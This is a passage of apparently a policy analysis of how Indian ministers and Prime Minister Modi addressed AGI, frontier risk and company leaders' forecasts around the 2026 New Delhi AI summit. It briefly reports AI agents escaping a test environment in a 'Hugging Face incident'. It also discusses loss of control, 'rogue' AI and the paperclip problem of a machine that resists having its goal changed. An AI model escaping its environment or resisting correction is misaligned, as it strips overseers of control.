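Even if Vaishnaw's figure was accurate in January 2026, it could fall as frontier models improve, because people only give AI work that it can do at the time. For example, companies might use AI for 100 kinds of task, of which small models can do 95. If frontier models then take on another 100 kinds that small models can't yet manage, such as running a research project, the small models' share falls from 95 per cent to 47.5 per cent, even though they are no worse than before.

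Tasks also differ in value. If 95 tasks are worth ₹100 each and another five are worth ₹10,000 each, a model that can do only the 95 captures 16 per cent of the total value. Nobody knows whether the value of real tasks is distributed this way. But if AI can do original science or design better AI, a few tasks could well be worth more than all the routine ones together. Those few tasks matter most in arguments about AGI.

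The best reply on Vaishnaw's behalf is that small models improve too, partly by learning from large ones. Abilities that only a frontier model has this year may run on a laptop a year or two later. Vaishnaw told Business Today that large language models "will become a commodity", and Al-Falih told the panel much the same, comparing AI to oil. If the delay is short and harmless, a country can save a lot of money by waiting. But the delay matters if a frontier model can find security flaws that nobody else can, or if its owner pulls further ahead by using it for research. Governments have also used oil as a weapon, even though it is a commodity.

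At the January briefing, Vaishnaw compared AI to the first innings of a multi-test cricket series and said that the way people train and use it could change significantly within years or even months. His example was the sudden move from mainframes to personal computers, which suggests that smaller, cheaper machines will prevail. The prospect of such rapid change is a fair warning to anyone investing in giant models, but it also undermines his own figure, since a share measured this early is a poor guide to the future. Personal computers also did not end the concentration of computing power, which later moved into the huge data centres that India is now competing to attract.

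### What ministry officials said about AGI

The ministry's most senior officials had many chances to mention AGI in public before the summit, but only Abhishek Singh, then head of the IndiaAI Mission, seems to have used the term.

He did so in a talk at an industry event in the year before the summit. After a short history of AI from 1956 to the chatbots of late 2022, he said that the world was entering the era of agents and of AI in physical machines, and that "many even speak about artificial general intelligence". He then turned to India's engineers, its badly organised datasets and the price of computing. Under the four-part test, this counts only as naming AGI, because he attributed the idea to other people, gave no definition or date, and did not connect it to the Mission's work. His other remark, in February 2026, was that India was not in the AGI race.

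Vaishnaw did not use the term AGI at Davos, at the January briefing or in the published excerpts from his summit remarks. In May 2025 he had predicted "humongous changes" from AI and told every industry to prepare, according to Rediff's *AI will bring in 'humongous changes'* (2025). The same prediction could have been made about electricity in 1900, so it does not count as an allusion to AGI. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior IT minister until mid-2024, was at least as ambitious for Indian AI when the Mission began, but he too talked about India's place in the industry, not about machines that match people.

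Krishnan came closest to addressing the question directly in an interview with The Hindu. A journalist mentioned a commentator who had likened AI now to COVID-19 in February 2020, when most people had heard of a distant virus but few expected it to upend their lives within weeks. The journalist then asked how the ministry saw the state of global AI research. Krishnan said that the practical use of agents was uncertain and that smaller, specialised tools would do society more good. He said agents might take over, "but it is still far off".

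This was the ministry's clearest forecast about advanced AI before the summit, and it was too cautious. Within months, the agents in the Hugging Face incident escaped their test environment. The forecast also conflicts with what Krishnan's subordinate, Singh, had told industry audiences, which was that an era of agents was already beginning. In the same interview, Krishnan accepted the IT companies' view that an "AI bot" could do many coding jobs, but he expected people to keep the work of understanding a client's business, choosing its data and installing the system. Vaishnaw's plan for India relies on that same work.

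Two days before the summit opened, Krishnan described AI as a general-purpose technology whose value lies in how widely it benefits society, as paraphrased in ANI's *India's AI ambitions rooted in intent to build truly inclusive ecosystem* (2026). Economists use this term for inventions such as the steam engine and electricity, which spread through almost every industry and take decades to have their full effect. The term fits AI well, and it explains why the ministry puts so much effort into training and access. But the comparison leaves out that AGI, unlike electricity, would be able to do people's jobs and design better AI.

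Outlook Business reported that in June 2026, after the summit, he told an audience at Software Technology Parks of India, a government body that supports software exporters, that there was no reason to fear AI and that India had to ride the wave. He was answering worries about jobs in the IT industry, so it would be unfair to quote him as dismissing bioweapons or loss of control.

### Which harms the techno-legal approach addresses

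Near the end of the Davos panel, Bremmer asked Vaishnaw how India used technology to govern AI. Vaishnaw said that a government can't just pass a law and "believe that everything will fall in place", and that it also needs technical tools. He said India was developing tools to reduce bias, to detect deepfakes accurately enough for a court to rely on the result (the machine-made transcript has "defects" instead of "deepfakes"), and to make a model unlearn particular material before a company deploys it.

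This use of "techno-legal" is looser than the one in the governance guidelines, where the term meant building legal rules into software. The labelling rules that the ministry issued shortly before the summit show how law and software can work together, since the law requires a label on AI-generated content and software attaches it. Platforms must also take down unlawful content within two to three hours, down from 24 to 36. Krishnan defended the labels as part of people's right to know what they are looking at. After consulting the industry, the ministry exempted film effects and automatic touch-ups by phone cameras.

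Detection is harder than labelling, because people who make malicious deepfakes will not label them. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine videos. If 20 out of every 1,000 videos are fake, it will flag 19 fakes and 49 genuine ones, so most of the flagged videos will be real. Vaishnaw was right that the standard should be evidence a judge can examine.

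Combining tools and law suits bias and deepfakes because they leave something to inspect, such as a set of loan decisions or a video. A model that can help somebody make a pathogen may show no sign of this ability until someone who intends harm asks for that help. The combination could still work for this risk if the law required developers to pass tests for dangerous abilities before release, but the ministry did not propose this.

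Smith told the panel that his other top issue, of two, was the use of AI in cyberattacks. Vaishnaw had already given his answer on regulation, and Bremmer did not ask him the question. Vaishnaw had more time at the summit a month later, where he said that the AI Safety Institute was working with universities on technical solutions to AI's harmful effects. In the published excerpts, he promised to be "very heavy on harmful impact" but did not mention cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control.

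## Modi's speeches in Paris and New Delhi

IT ministry officials said very little about machines surpassing human intelligence, but Prime Minister Narendra Modi raised the subject in the closing lines of his speech to the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. "Some people worry about machines becoming superior in intelligence to humans," he said, according to the text PMIndia published. He answered that nobody but humans "holds the key to our collective future and shared destiny", and that this sense of responsibility must guide them.

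### Machines "superior in intelligence"

Modi's remark about machines surpassing people, and not just matching them, alludes to AGI and more exactly to superintelligence. The remark would not make sense about a technology like electricity. But he used neither term, gave no date, and attributed the worry to "some people" without saying whether he shared it.

If Modi's answer is taken as a prediction that humans will stay in charge, it assumes what it needs to prove. Tigers are much stronger than people, but because people are cleverer, the tigers' survival in India depends on what people decide about forests and poaching. Those who worry about superior machines think humans could end up in the tigers' position, so telling them that humans hold the key does not ease their fear of losing it.

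His remark about responsibility suggests a better reading, that humans are building these machines and must answer for what they build. That addresses part of the worry, because people who still have a choice can decline to build something they can't control. But it requires a further step, such as a limit on development or a test that developers must pass first, and Modi did not propose one. "Us humans" also includes many people who had no say, since a handful of companies, mostly American and Chinese, were deciding how capable the next models would be.

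Earlier in the speech, Modi argued for smaller and more efficient models, pointing out that the human brain composes poetry and designs spaceships on less power than most lightbulbs use. If so, intelligence doesn't inherently need a giant data centre, and machines probably have a lot of room to improve, which makes the worry more plausible.

Most of the speech was about more immediate problems. Modi began with an AI app that can explain a medical report in plain language but, when asked to draw someone writing with their left hand, will probably show them using their right, because right-handed writers dominate its training data. He then discussed jobs, clean energy and access for poorer countries. He also said AI was very different from earlier milestones in technology, citing its scale, its speed and how much countries depend on one another.

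### The present and the future

In Paris, Modi offered to host the next meeting (*PM Modi's Closing Remarks at AI Action Summit*). He inaugurated it in New Delhi on 19 February 2026 with a speech in Hindi mixed with a good deal of English. He told the delegates that the real question was not what AI "can do in the future" but what "we do" with it "in the present" (*PM Modi outlines the M.A.N.A.V. vision for AI*, 2026, translated from the Hindi).

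The government's English version, PMIndia's *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), differs slightly from Modi's Hindi speech. It has "choose to do" where he said only "do". It also adds "rather than reckless" to his question about how to make AI sensitive and responsible, which makes the English slightly more cautionary than the Hindi.

Taken literally, his distinction doesn't work, because people often need some idea of what AI will do later to decide what to do now. For a student who starts a four-year engineering degree in 2026, whether the degree is worth the money depends partly on what AI can do by 2030.

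Modi distrusted forecasts about AI on historical grounds. He said that nobody who first struck a spark from stone, wrote down speech or sent a wireless signal imagined what would follow, and that today's predictions about AI capture only the first signs of its impact. That uncertainty is a fair reason to concentrate on the present and at least as good a reason to prepare for several different futures, including some that now look extreme.

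Modi probably wanted people to take responsibility instead of speculating, not to ignore the future. Just before this passage, he had said that we must also worry about what form of AI we will leave to coming generations. Still, he set aside the question that company leaders at the same summit were answering with dates.

In the speech, Modi said that AI was making machines intelligent, and that the world was moving from machine learning to "learning machines". Electricity did neither, but these remarks don't clearly allude to AGI, because a chess program can learn too and Modi did not suggest that machines would match or surpass people. He said AI did even more to multiply human ability. Four days later, in the signed article *Shaping a Human-Centric Future for AI*, Modi (2026) put AI "in the same league as fire, writing, electricity and the internet".

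### The five parts of MANAV

The speech centred on a framework whose initials spell *manav* (human). Modi gave each part an English heading and explained it briefly, mostly in Hindi.

| Part | His explanation (translated) | What he left open |
|---|---|---|
| Moral and Ethical Systems | AI should be based on ethical guidelines | Whose guidelines |
| Accountable Governance | Transparent rules and robust oversight | Who oversees, and with what powers |
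| National Sovereignty | Whoever's data it is, the right is theirs | Whether that means a person, a company or a country |
| Accessible and Inclusive | AI should be a multiplier, not a monopoly | How to prevent a monopoly |
| Valid and Legitimate | AI should be lawful and verifiable | What to verify, and who checks |

Modi's explanation of sovereignty was translated inconsistently. In the government's English version of the speech, data belongs "to those who generate it", while in the official summary by PMIndia (2026), it belongs "to its rightful owner". In Modi's signed article, the principle is respect for "national rights over data". These wordings could lead to quite different laws. If a farmer asks a crop-advice app about a diseased field, the record belongs to the farmer under the first wording and to whoever the law decides under the second. Under the third, the Indian state may have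 a claim on it that the farmer can't refuse.

Every version of this part of MANAV covers only data. The IT ministry used "sovereign" mainly for models and computing power, where India depends more on foreign companies.

"Robust oversight" and "verifiable" are the terms most obviously relevant to frontier risk. A government could use them to justify either testing a model for dangerous abilities before release or putting a label on a video. Modi did not indicate that he had the more demanding meaning in mind.

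### Nuclear power and satellite navigation

Modi said humanity had faced questions like those about AI before, and that the most powerful example was nuclear power. People had seen both its destruction and its benefits. This was the gravest comparison in the speech, and he spent only a few sentences on it. He said AI would bring disruption without direction and solutions with the right direction (translated).

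Modi's comparison of AI to nuclear technology counts against his preference for focusing on the present over the future. When Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in 1939 that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs, nobody had built one, so he was right to consider what the technology could do in future. Governments also licensed reactors, guarded uranium and accepted international inspections rather than relying on good direction alone, and Modi did not propose equivalents for AI. The comparison is also weaker for loss of control than for misuse, since a bomb is dangerous because of the people who have it and is not expected to resist being dismantled.

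Modi also said that people should give AI an open sky but keep the command in their own hands. He compared this to GPS, which suggests a route but leaves the final decision on direction to us (translated).

The comparison to a driver who makes the final call on a route fits a doctor who asks an AI system for a second opinion on a scan. It fits AI agents less well, because they carry out many steps without stopping to ask. The final call also protects drivers only if they can tell when the route is wrong. A driver can see that the road ends in a river, but an official asked to approve 10,000 lines of AI-written code may have only another AI system to check it against. People will also check a system's work less carefully the better it usually performs.

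He had expressed the idea more formally three months earlier, at the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025. According to PMIndia's *PM's statement during the G20 Summit Session 3*, he said that "the ultimate responsibility for decision-making" must always stay with human beings. Responsibility is easier to keep than control, because a minister can be answerable for a decision that a machine in effect made and nobody in the ministry understood.

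### Fear and fortune

Near the end of the New Delhi speech, Modi divided people into those who see *bhay* (fear) in AI, and always talk about it that way, and those who see *bhagya* (fortune). He said with pride that India saw *bhagya* and *bhavishya* (the future). The official English version keeps the alliteration with "fear", "fortune" and "future". But *bhagya* means fate or good luck more than wealth, so he was promising a happy destiny as well as money.

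This quotable passage drew too sharp a division, since many people see both. Modi had just done so himself when he compared AI to nuclear power and called for standards on deepfakes. People can study how a technology might fail without opposing it. Modi also treated fear as a habit of certain people, which let him avoid asking whether any particular fear was justified.

His signed article leaves out both this contrast and the nuclear comparison. The Indian embassy in Sweden was among those that published it, so perhaps his staff thought foreign readers would prefer a calmer text.

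### Would open code make AI safer?

Modi said that some countries and companies regard AI as a "strategic asset" to be developed in secret, but that India thinks differently. He said AI would benefit the world only if its makers shared it, and that with open code, millions of young people could make it better and safer (translated).

Publishing the code of ordinary software often makes it safer, because more people read it and find flaws, and the developer can send everyone the fix. An AI model's behaviour depends mainly on its parameters rather than its code, and nobody can read parameters like a program. Publishing them still helps with safety. Researchers in Chennai can test a model for bias in Tamil without asking the developer's permission, and no foreign company can switch off a copy that an Indian hospital runs on its own computers.

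The objection to open models is that people who want to do harm can download them too. The Finance Ministry's economists had also left this out when they recommended open models.

The type of harm matters. Suppose a million people download a model and one in 100,000 of them, or ten people, wants to hurt others. If the worst they can do is commit fraud, the work of the other 999,990 may well outweigh the harm. If the model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, one of the ten could be enough to cause a disaster, and the improvements everyone else makes won't stop that person.

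Modi's claim is therefore plausible for most models and doubtful for the most dangerous ones. If an ability is already widely available, publishing another model that has it does little extra damage. Defenders can also gain more than attackers, for instance when software owners use an open model to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. But someone has to test the model beforehand to know whether either is true, because a release can't be reversed.

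The nuclear comparison is awkward for Modi here as well, because governments that share reactor technology still keep weapon designs secret. He had been warier in March 2024, when he told Bill Gates of "significant risks" in putting powerful technologies such as AI "in unskilled hands", according to Tandon's *Watermarking AI-generated visuals, deepfakes a must*. An open release makes a model available to everyone, including unskilled users. In the signed article "open code" became "open platforms", which might commit India to less. By June 2026, according to PMIndia, he was asking the G7 to give democratic nations access to frontier models for cybersecurity.

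### The harms he named

In his New Delhi speech, Modi said deepfakes and fabricated content were destabilising open societies. He called for watermarks, global standards and authenticity labels like the nutrition labels on food. He also wanted an AI space for children that was safe and guided by families, and compared this to the way schools choose what goes into a syllabus. He wanted to democratise AI so that people would not become mere data points or raw material for it, and he warned briefly against monopoly.

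Modi did not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism, or describe loss of control as a danger, though his advice to keep the command in human hands makes sense only if people could lose it. None of the harms he discussed requires a frontier model, and all were familiar by 2026.

Modi listed more concerns about AI in Paris than in New Delhi. In Paris, he included bias, disinformation and cyber security, and called job losses AI's "most feared disruption". In New Delhi, he described work as "a new opportunity" and predicted more creative and meaningful jobs.

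### The paperclip problem

On the day of the New Delhi speech, Modi also addressed a session for leaders, and his remarks there were much closer to the concerns behind AGI. According to PMIndia's official English text, *PM's remarks in Leaders' Plenary Session during the India AI Impact Summit*, he cited the "paperclip problem", in which a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips may use up all the world's resources to make them.

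The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this thought experiment famous in the early 2000s, and his machine was a superintelligence. The machine has to be something like that, since one that people could outwit would never get control of the world's resources. By choosing this example, Modi alluded to AI that surpasses people, though he did not say so explicitly. He also named loss of control, a frontier risk missing from his better-known speech.

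He concluded that AI needs clear human values and guidance, and that humans must always set the direction. The first part is right, but the second misses the difficulty, because a human did set the direction in the story. The machine does exactly what its owner asked, and disaster follows because the owner left out everything else that people care about. Leaving the final decision to humans, as with GPS, helps only if the machine will still let someone change its goal.

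His other two suggestions were more practical. He wanted a trusted global framework for training data, and he asked AI platforms to adopt a "glass-box approach" in which outsiders can see and verify their safety rules. Three weeks earlier, the Finance Ministry's economists had made a similar demand about test results. This kind of openness would be useful whether or not AGI is near.

| Test | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, opening speech | New Delhi, leaders' session |
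|---|---|---|---|
| Names AGI or superintelligence | No | No | No |
| Alludes to machines that match or surpass people | Yes | No | Yes, through the paperclip example |
| Gives or accepts a date | No | No | No |
| Bases a policy on it | No | No | No; a general call for human values |
| Frontier risks mentioned (separate tally) | Cyber security, in a list | None | Loss of control |

### Before and around the summit

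Modi's strongest statement about severe risk came before the IndiaAI Mission existed. On 12 December 2023, about six weeks after the Bletchley summit, he opened a meeting of the Global Partnership on AI, an international group that India was about to chair. He said AI could be the century's most important tool of development but could also play the "greatest role in destroying the 21st century" (PMIndia, *PM's address at the inauguration of GPAI Summit 2023*, 2023). He spoke of threats to cyber security and of terrorists obtaining AI-equipped weapons. He called for a global framework that included protocols for testing and deploying "high-risk or frontier AI tools", and urged the world to complete it without delay.

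Modi also asked how much testing a tool should undergo before release, and whether auditors could rate tools red, yellow or green by capability. Such ratings would have answered the objection to open code, since a government could encourage developers to publish green models and hold back red ones.

The 2023 speech changes the finding on frontier risk but not the one on AGI. The AGI finding stands because weapons could ruin a century without any machine being smarter than a person. On frontier risk, Modi had already made the case for testing the most capable models himself, so ignorance can't explain why he left it out of the opening speech in New Delhi.

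He repeated some of this in later remarks. In an interview with the news agency ANI around the summit, which the government's PMIndia website published as *India should be among the top three AI superpowers globally*, he called for a global compact on AI with human oversight, safety built into the design, transparency, and strict bans on using AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism. He had given the G20 almost the same list. Neither version includes the protocols for testing frontier AI. Governments can make developers test their models, but a ban on terrorist use adds little by itself, because terrorism is already illegal and terrorists don't obey bans.

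Modi gave his fullest answer about human and machine intelligence in March 2025, when the American podcaster Lex Fridman asked whether he worried that AI would replace humans. According to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Narendra Modi*, he replied that people in every era had portrayed technology as a challenge to humanity, and that each time humans adapted and "stayed a step ahead". Humans did adapt, but earlier machines mostly took over muscle power and routine calculation, and people moved to work that needed judgement. If AI can learn that work too, the past is a poor guide. Modi relied on the same history in Paris and in the ANI interview, when he said that technology changes the nature of work but doesn't make it disappear.

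Modi accepted that AI might achieve more in future but did not believe it could replace human imagination. The English version on narendramodi.in is worded differently but makes the same point. The claim held up poorly, since by 2026 AI was producing original research. Modi then asked whether AI could care for others as people do. But a machine would not need to care about anyone to surpass people at intellectual work, and one that did so without caring is close to what worried the people he mentioned in Paris.

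Modi did sometimes talk about the future. In the ANI interview he set out a vision for 2047, the centenary of independence, in which India is among the top three AI superpowers and Indian models serve billions of people in their own languages. Although 2047 is well beyond the dates that company leaders were giving for AGI, he still described AI as a tool that people use.

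## Company leaders' AGI forecasts in New Delhi and officials' responses

On 19 February 2026, the heads of three leading AI companies told the New Delhi summit that machines could match or overtake people at most intellectual work within a few years. Dario Amodei of Anthropic spoke at 10:00 a.m., Sam Altman of OpenAI at 12:45 p.m. and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at 1:30 p.m. All three met with Modi and Vaishnaw that afternoon.

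The table draws on the speech transcripts in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Dario Amodei*, *Keynote-Sam Altman* and *Keynote-Demis Hassabis* (all 2026).

| | Amodei | Altman | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is coming | AI that surpasses most people at most cognitive tasks | Early versions of "true superintelligence" | AGI |
| When | "A small number of years" | Perhaps a couple of years | "Maybe within the next five years" |
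| Conditions | None stated | If progress continues on its current path; "we could be wrong" | Nobody yet knows how the technology will develop |
| Dangers | AI acting on its own, misuse by individuals and governments, lost jobs | Concentrated power, new pathogens, new kinds of war, lost jobs | No particular harm named |
| What he asked for | Joint testing of models with India, shared data on jobs | An international body like the nuclear inspectorate, the IAEA | Guardrails, monitoring and a debate that includes non-technologists |

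### What the forecasts meant

Altman gave the most ambitious forecast. He said that a superintelligence would, at some point in its development, run a major company better than any executive or do better research than the best scientists. He didn't say that the early versions would be that good, so his forecast could come true with a much less capable system.

Altman added that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them. He called the statement extraordinary and asked his audience to take it seriously, but he gave no way to measure intellectual capacity. Whether the forecast is alarming depends on what counts as capacity. Ten billion copies of a model no cleverer than an average clerk would exceed humanity in the total amount of thinking, but they might add very little to the ability to solve the hardest problems.

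Altman gave more concrete warnings, saying that very capable open-source biology models would become available and could help people create new pathogens, and that all of society would have to prepare a defence. Modi had argued at the summit that morning that open code would let millions of young people make AI safer, and Altman's biology example was the main exception to that argument.

Altman also wanted to spread AI widely. He argued that some things will go wrong if many people share control, but that this is better than one company or country gaining total control. This trade-off is hardest to defend for pathogens, as it is with open code, which is presumably why he also asked for regulation and an international body that could react quickly. He preferred to release each more capable system so that society could get used to it, which is also how OpenAI earns its money.

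On 18 February, Hassabis said AGI could be five to eight years away, according to IANS's *AGI on the horizon, AI a huge opportunity for India's youth* (2026). The next day he said it might come within five years. The difference suggests that such estimates are imprecise, and policies based on them should use a range.

Hassabis set a high standard for AGI. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that at the summit he defined it as a system with the full range of cognitive abilities and proposed an "Einstein Test" for it. The test's name suggests that he expects scientific genius, which most office work does not require. A system could therefore replace many Indian software engineers years before he would call it AGI.

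He compared AGI's arrival to that of fire or electricity, and said it would have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. In the afternoon he multiplied the two figures and got 100 times the impact, but 100 is the multiple for change per year, since ten times the change would happen in a tenth of the time. The total impact would still be ten times as large. For a government, the yearly figure is arguably more important, because courts, colleges and pension schemes can only adapt so fast.

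Modi and his officials also often compared AI to electricity, so they could have thought Hassabis agreed with them. But he expected the change to take about a decade, while the ministry, in its economic case, treats AI as the kind of invention whose effects normally take several decades.

Amodei described something that meets the usual definition of AGI, though he did not use the term. He spoke of "a country of geniuses in a data center", meaning AI agents that are better than most people at most things and can coordinate at superhuman speed. This is an easier standard than Hassabis's, since a system could be better than most people at physics without matching Einstein. The two men may therefore have disagreed less about the pace of progress than their dates suggest.

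In a separate conversation at the summit, Amodei said that AI systems must be safe and predictable, and must stay under human control when they act on their own (Outlook Business' *Benefits of AI to Be Bigger for Global South, India* (2026)). He also said that companies were slow to adopt even very advanced models (The Core, 2026). This gives some support to the Finance Ministry's economists, who had argued that slow adoption would give India time to prepare. But slow adoption by companies does nothing to delay misuse, because criminals can use the models before companies adopt them.

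All three leaders had products to sell, and India was a large market for each company. This is a reason to discount their forecast dates but not to ignore them, because the leaders had also seen unreleased models that no official in Delhi could inspect.

By December 2026 the forecasts looked less far-fetched than they had in February. AI had solved open problems in mathematics that leading specialists could not, so it already met part of Altman's description in that field, and several prominent forecasters had moved their predicted dates earlier. Hassabis himself had gone further in June, telling an audience at Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that people would look back on the present as "the foothills of the singularity", a term for the point at which AI progress becomes too fast to predict.

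### The afternoon with Modi

Vaishnaw called on about 28 company heads in turn to address the prime minister. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Leaders’ Plenary* (2026), nobody at the meeting said "AGI" or "superintelligence", including the three men who had publicly forecast them a few hours earlier.

Altman spoke to Modi of a seismic shift and "a huge disruption to many ways of life", but did not mention 2028, superintelligence or pathogens. Hassabis repeated his comparison with the Industrial Revolution but not his five-year timeframe. Amodei mentioned risks in general terms and offered to help track AI's effect on the Indian economy. Modi and Vaishnaw also said nothing about AGI at this meeting, but their silence is weaker evidence than it might seem, because no visitor had given them a date to accept or reject.

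Vaishnaw mostly answered with thanks. He told Amodei that his picture with Altman had already gone viral. Modi had joined hands with the company leaders on stage, which left the two rivals and former OpenAI colleagues awkwardly close to each other. In June, The Wire (2026) reported that Amodei had called the summit "extremely disorganised". When Altman finished, Vaishnaw said they were moving "from the model layer to the services layer" and called on Accenture, treating the forecasters as suppliers of one layer in the government's five-layer scheme.

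The minister, Vaishnaw, did follow up on some subjects. When Jeetu Patel of the network equipment maker Cisco finished speaking without mentioning "Make in India", the government's manufacturing campaign, Vaishnaw told him that he had to commit to it in front of the prime minister. After the head of the memory-chip maker Micron spoke, Vaishnaw promoted eight Indian chip-packaging plants that were due to open. When he thanked one investor, he named the exact sum the investor had pledged.

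Nikesh Arora, the Indian-born head of the American security company Palo Alto Networks, gave Vaishnaw a good opportunity to ask about severe risk. Arora said the leading developers were in an arms race and paying too little attention to security. He warned that AI "could go rogue on us" if nobody developed kill switches alongside it, and that hostile states could take systems over. He also asked who would be responsible when an autonomous agent did something wrong. His company sells protection against such threats, but his were the plainest remarks about loss of control that afternoon. Vaishnaw thanked him and moved on to Mukesh Ambani, the chairman of Reliance Industries.

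The investor Vinod Khosla predicted that the 2030s would be "a chaotic era". Unlike most of the others, he drew a policy from his forecast. He wanted India to give every citizen free AI doctors and every child a free AI tutor before the 2030s, so that voters would have a reason to put up with the disruption. The minister, Vaishnaw, could have supported this development policy without any opinion on AGI, and he did not discuss the forecast behind it.

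Rishi Sunak, who had hosted the Bletchley summit as Britain's prime minister, said the companies in the room would spend 20 times as much on AI that year as the United States had spent on the whole Manhattan Project. He recalled a meeting in Downing Street with Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, and said faster progress had made their conversation about safety even more relevant. He told Modi and the executives that a leader's first duty was to keep citizens safe.

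Modi spoke last, in Hindi. He returned to that morning's contrast between people who see fear in AI and people who see fortune, and placed himself in the second group. He also said the government was ready to make any necessary policy changes. After Arora and Sunak, this was the closest anyone came to answering the warnings, and it concerned how people should feel about AI. Modi didn't say whether he expected machines to overtake people, or what he would do if a system went rogue.

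In a post on X that PMIndia (2026) reproduced, he described the meeting as focused on "scaling AI responsibly", international collaboration and growth.

The forecasts reached someone close to Indian policy. Balaraman Ravindran, who had chaired the committee behind the governance guidelines, held a public conversation with Hassabis at the summit. *Why AI Still Cannot Match the Human Brain* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026) reported Hassabis's view that AI was still far less efficient than the brain. Modi had made the same comparison in Paris. The comparison is accurate but has little bearing on when AGI will arrive, because a company can run an inefficient machine as long as the results are worth more than the electricity.

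### What officials took from the visitors

At a press briefing the next day, Vaishnaw said investment pledges had passed $250 billion for infrastructure and about $20 billion for venture capital in advanced technology, according to Digital Watch. He considered the sums less important than the global confidence they indicated in India's role "in the new AI age".

Some of the companies had told Modi their figures in person.

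| Who | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance and its telecoms arm, Jio | ₹10 lakh crore (about $110 billion) | Seven years from 2026 |
| Google | $15 billion, including an AI hub in Visakhapatnam | Not stated |
| General Catalyst, an investment firm | About $5 billion, for Indian start-ups | Five years |
| FedEx | About ₹10,000 crore (about $1.1 billion) | Now, doubling within three years |
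| Lightspeed, an investment firm | Close to $1 billion, for Indian start-ups | Already committed over 17 years |

These sums are not directly comparable. Lightspeed's refers to past investments, FedEx's covers parcels as well as AI, and pledged data centres still have to be built. Reliance's pledge is about 96 times the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget and, if Vaishnaw counted it, makes up over two-fifths of his infrastructure total.

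Ambani borrowed Hassabis's "ten times" figure when he announced the investment, saying that India had missed the first industrial revolution and was ready for one ten times bigger. Arora used the same figure to argue that India would have to retrain people quickly enough to avoid social disruption. The figure was easy to reuse because it supported both a case for investment and a warning about disruption. Altman's 2028 forecast would have raised awkward questions about any seven-year plan.

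The AI laboratories' presence in India consisted more of customers and offices than of factories. Altman said that over 100 million Indians used ChatGPT every week and that more than a third of them were students. Eastern Mirror (2026) reported that India had become OpenAI's second-largest market after the United States and its fastest-growing market for Codex, a tool that writes software. Anthropic had just opened an office in Bengaluru, its second in Asia after Tokyo (Business Today, 2026), and announced a partnership with the outsourcing company Infosys. It was also working with Indian charities on education, farming and health, and on tests of how well its models handle Indian languages.

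These deals put officials in an odd position because Infosys earns much of its income from work that Amodei expected AI to do better than most people within a few years. The partnership could make the company more productive or help AI replace it. Amodei expected both economic growth and "a time of disruption". He offered to share data on how people use Anthropic's models, which would help officials see which of these was happening but couldn't show what the next model will do.

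Modi told the executives that he gave them a new task whenever they met, and several reported on theirs. Google's Sundar Pichai said Modi had challenged the company to work on farming, health care and languages. The head of Adobe, which makes creative software, said Modi had asked him to work on creativity and on proof of where content comes from.

Nandan Nilekani, the chairman of Infosys, said that when he talked to Modi on 8 January about using AI to help farmers, Modi asked why it couldn't help with cattle, since a sick cow can't tell anyone what is wrong. Modi's office met Krishnan, Singh and the dairy cooperative Amul the same day. A service for Amul's 3.6 million farmers went live on 11 February, nearly five weeks later, though Nilekani said it took three.

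The prime minister and the ministry could act quickly on something a technology executive told them. None of the tasks the executives mentioned involved testing a frontier model or preparing for AGI. The executives were speaking in front of Modi and may have chosen their most cheerful examples, but the tasks closely match his public priorities.

### Did officials disbelieve the forecasts?

The officials may have thought the forecasts were wrong, or not thought about them much. Or they may have accepted that AI was advancing very fast and seen nothing to gain from arguing about dates.

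The main evidence that officials doubted the forecasts is Krishnan's "still far off" remark and Vaishnaw's 95 per cent claim for small models. That claim is hard to reconcile with a belief that giant models would soon outdo the best scientists. After the summit's keynotes, Vaishnaw was still praising the quality of Indian models built with few resources. He did not mention AGI in his opening statement to the press on 20 February or in his first round of answers.

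The first row of journalists did not ask the minister about Altman's forecast either, though Altman had made it only a day before. They asked about guardrails, the declaration, the spread of AI to the poorest Indians and, in one case, the rules for television ratings. Since nobody raised the forecast with him, the minister can hardly be blamed for not responding to it.

The best evidence for the other interpretation comes from Modi. His opening speech, published by PMIndia (2026), treats today's predictions as only early signs of AI's impact, and he also cited the paperclip problem. Both remarks suggest that he expects progress to continue. Vaishnaw had also asked experts on 18 February for concrete suggestions for making AI safe, according to Open's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). At the briefing, he promised that a larger second phase of the IndiaAI Mission would bring "a new level of safety"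 as well as new models and more computing power.

Modi also had a reason as host to avoid the subject, because rejecting Altman's date would have meant contradicting a guest from whose company he wanted more investment. The visitors didn't press him, and Hassabis told reporters that India's approach to AI policy was "very sensible" (Outlook Business' *AI is a Huge Opportunity for India's Youth*). Altman had said that nobody knew exactly what would happen and that society would have to work it out step by step, which was itself an argument for avoiding dates.

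I think the first interpretation fits the IT ministry better and the second fits Modi, though neither is certain. Krishnan expressed scepticism about the timing. Modi talked as if almost anything might happen, which he could have done whether he believed Altman or had never considered 2028. There may be no single official belief, because a government can pursue data centres without its members agreeing on what the data centres will eventually run.

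The investment total does not show whether the Indian government expected AGI or ordinary growth in chatbots and online video, because it would want data centres on its territory in either case. Nearly all of the money was also private, so the total mostly shows what companies believed.

The contents of the Mission's second phase would be better evidence of whether officials privately accepted the forecasts. If they did, they should want measures that would make little sense otherwise, such as contracts guaranteeing access to foreign frontier models, a team to test those models before Indians use them, and plans for a sudden fall in outsourcing work. If they disbelieved the forecasts, the second phase should be a larger version of the first. Whether India accepts Amodei's offer to test models together is an easier check, because accepting would require little of officials and would not publicly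 commit anyone to a date for AGI.

Internal papers would be more conclusive. Officials normally brief a prime minister before he meets a foreign executive, and the notes for Modi's meetings with Altman and Hassabis would show whether anyone had told him about their forecasts and what advice came with them. An MP could also ask the IT minister in writing whether the ministry has its own estimate of when AGI will arrive, and even a reply that it has none would be informative.

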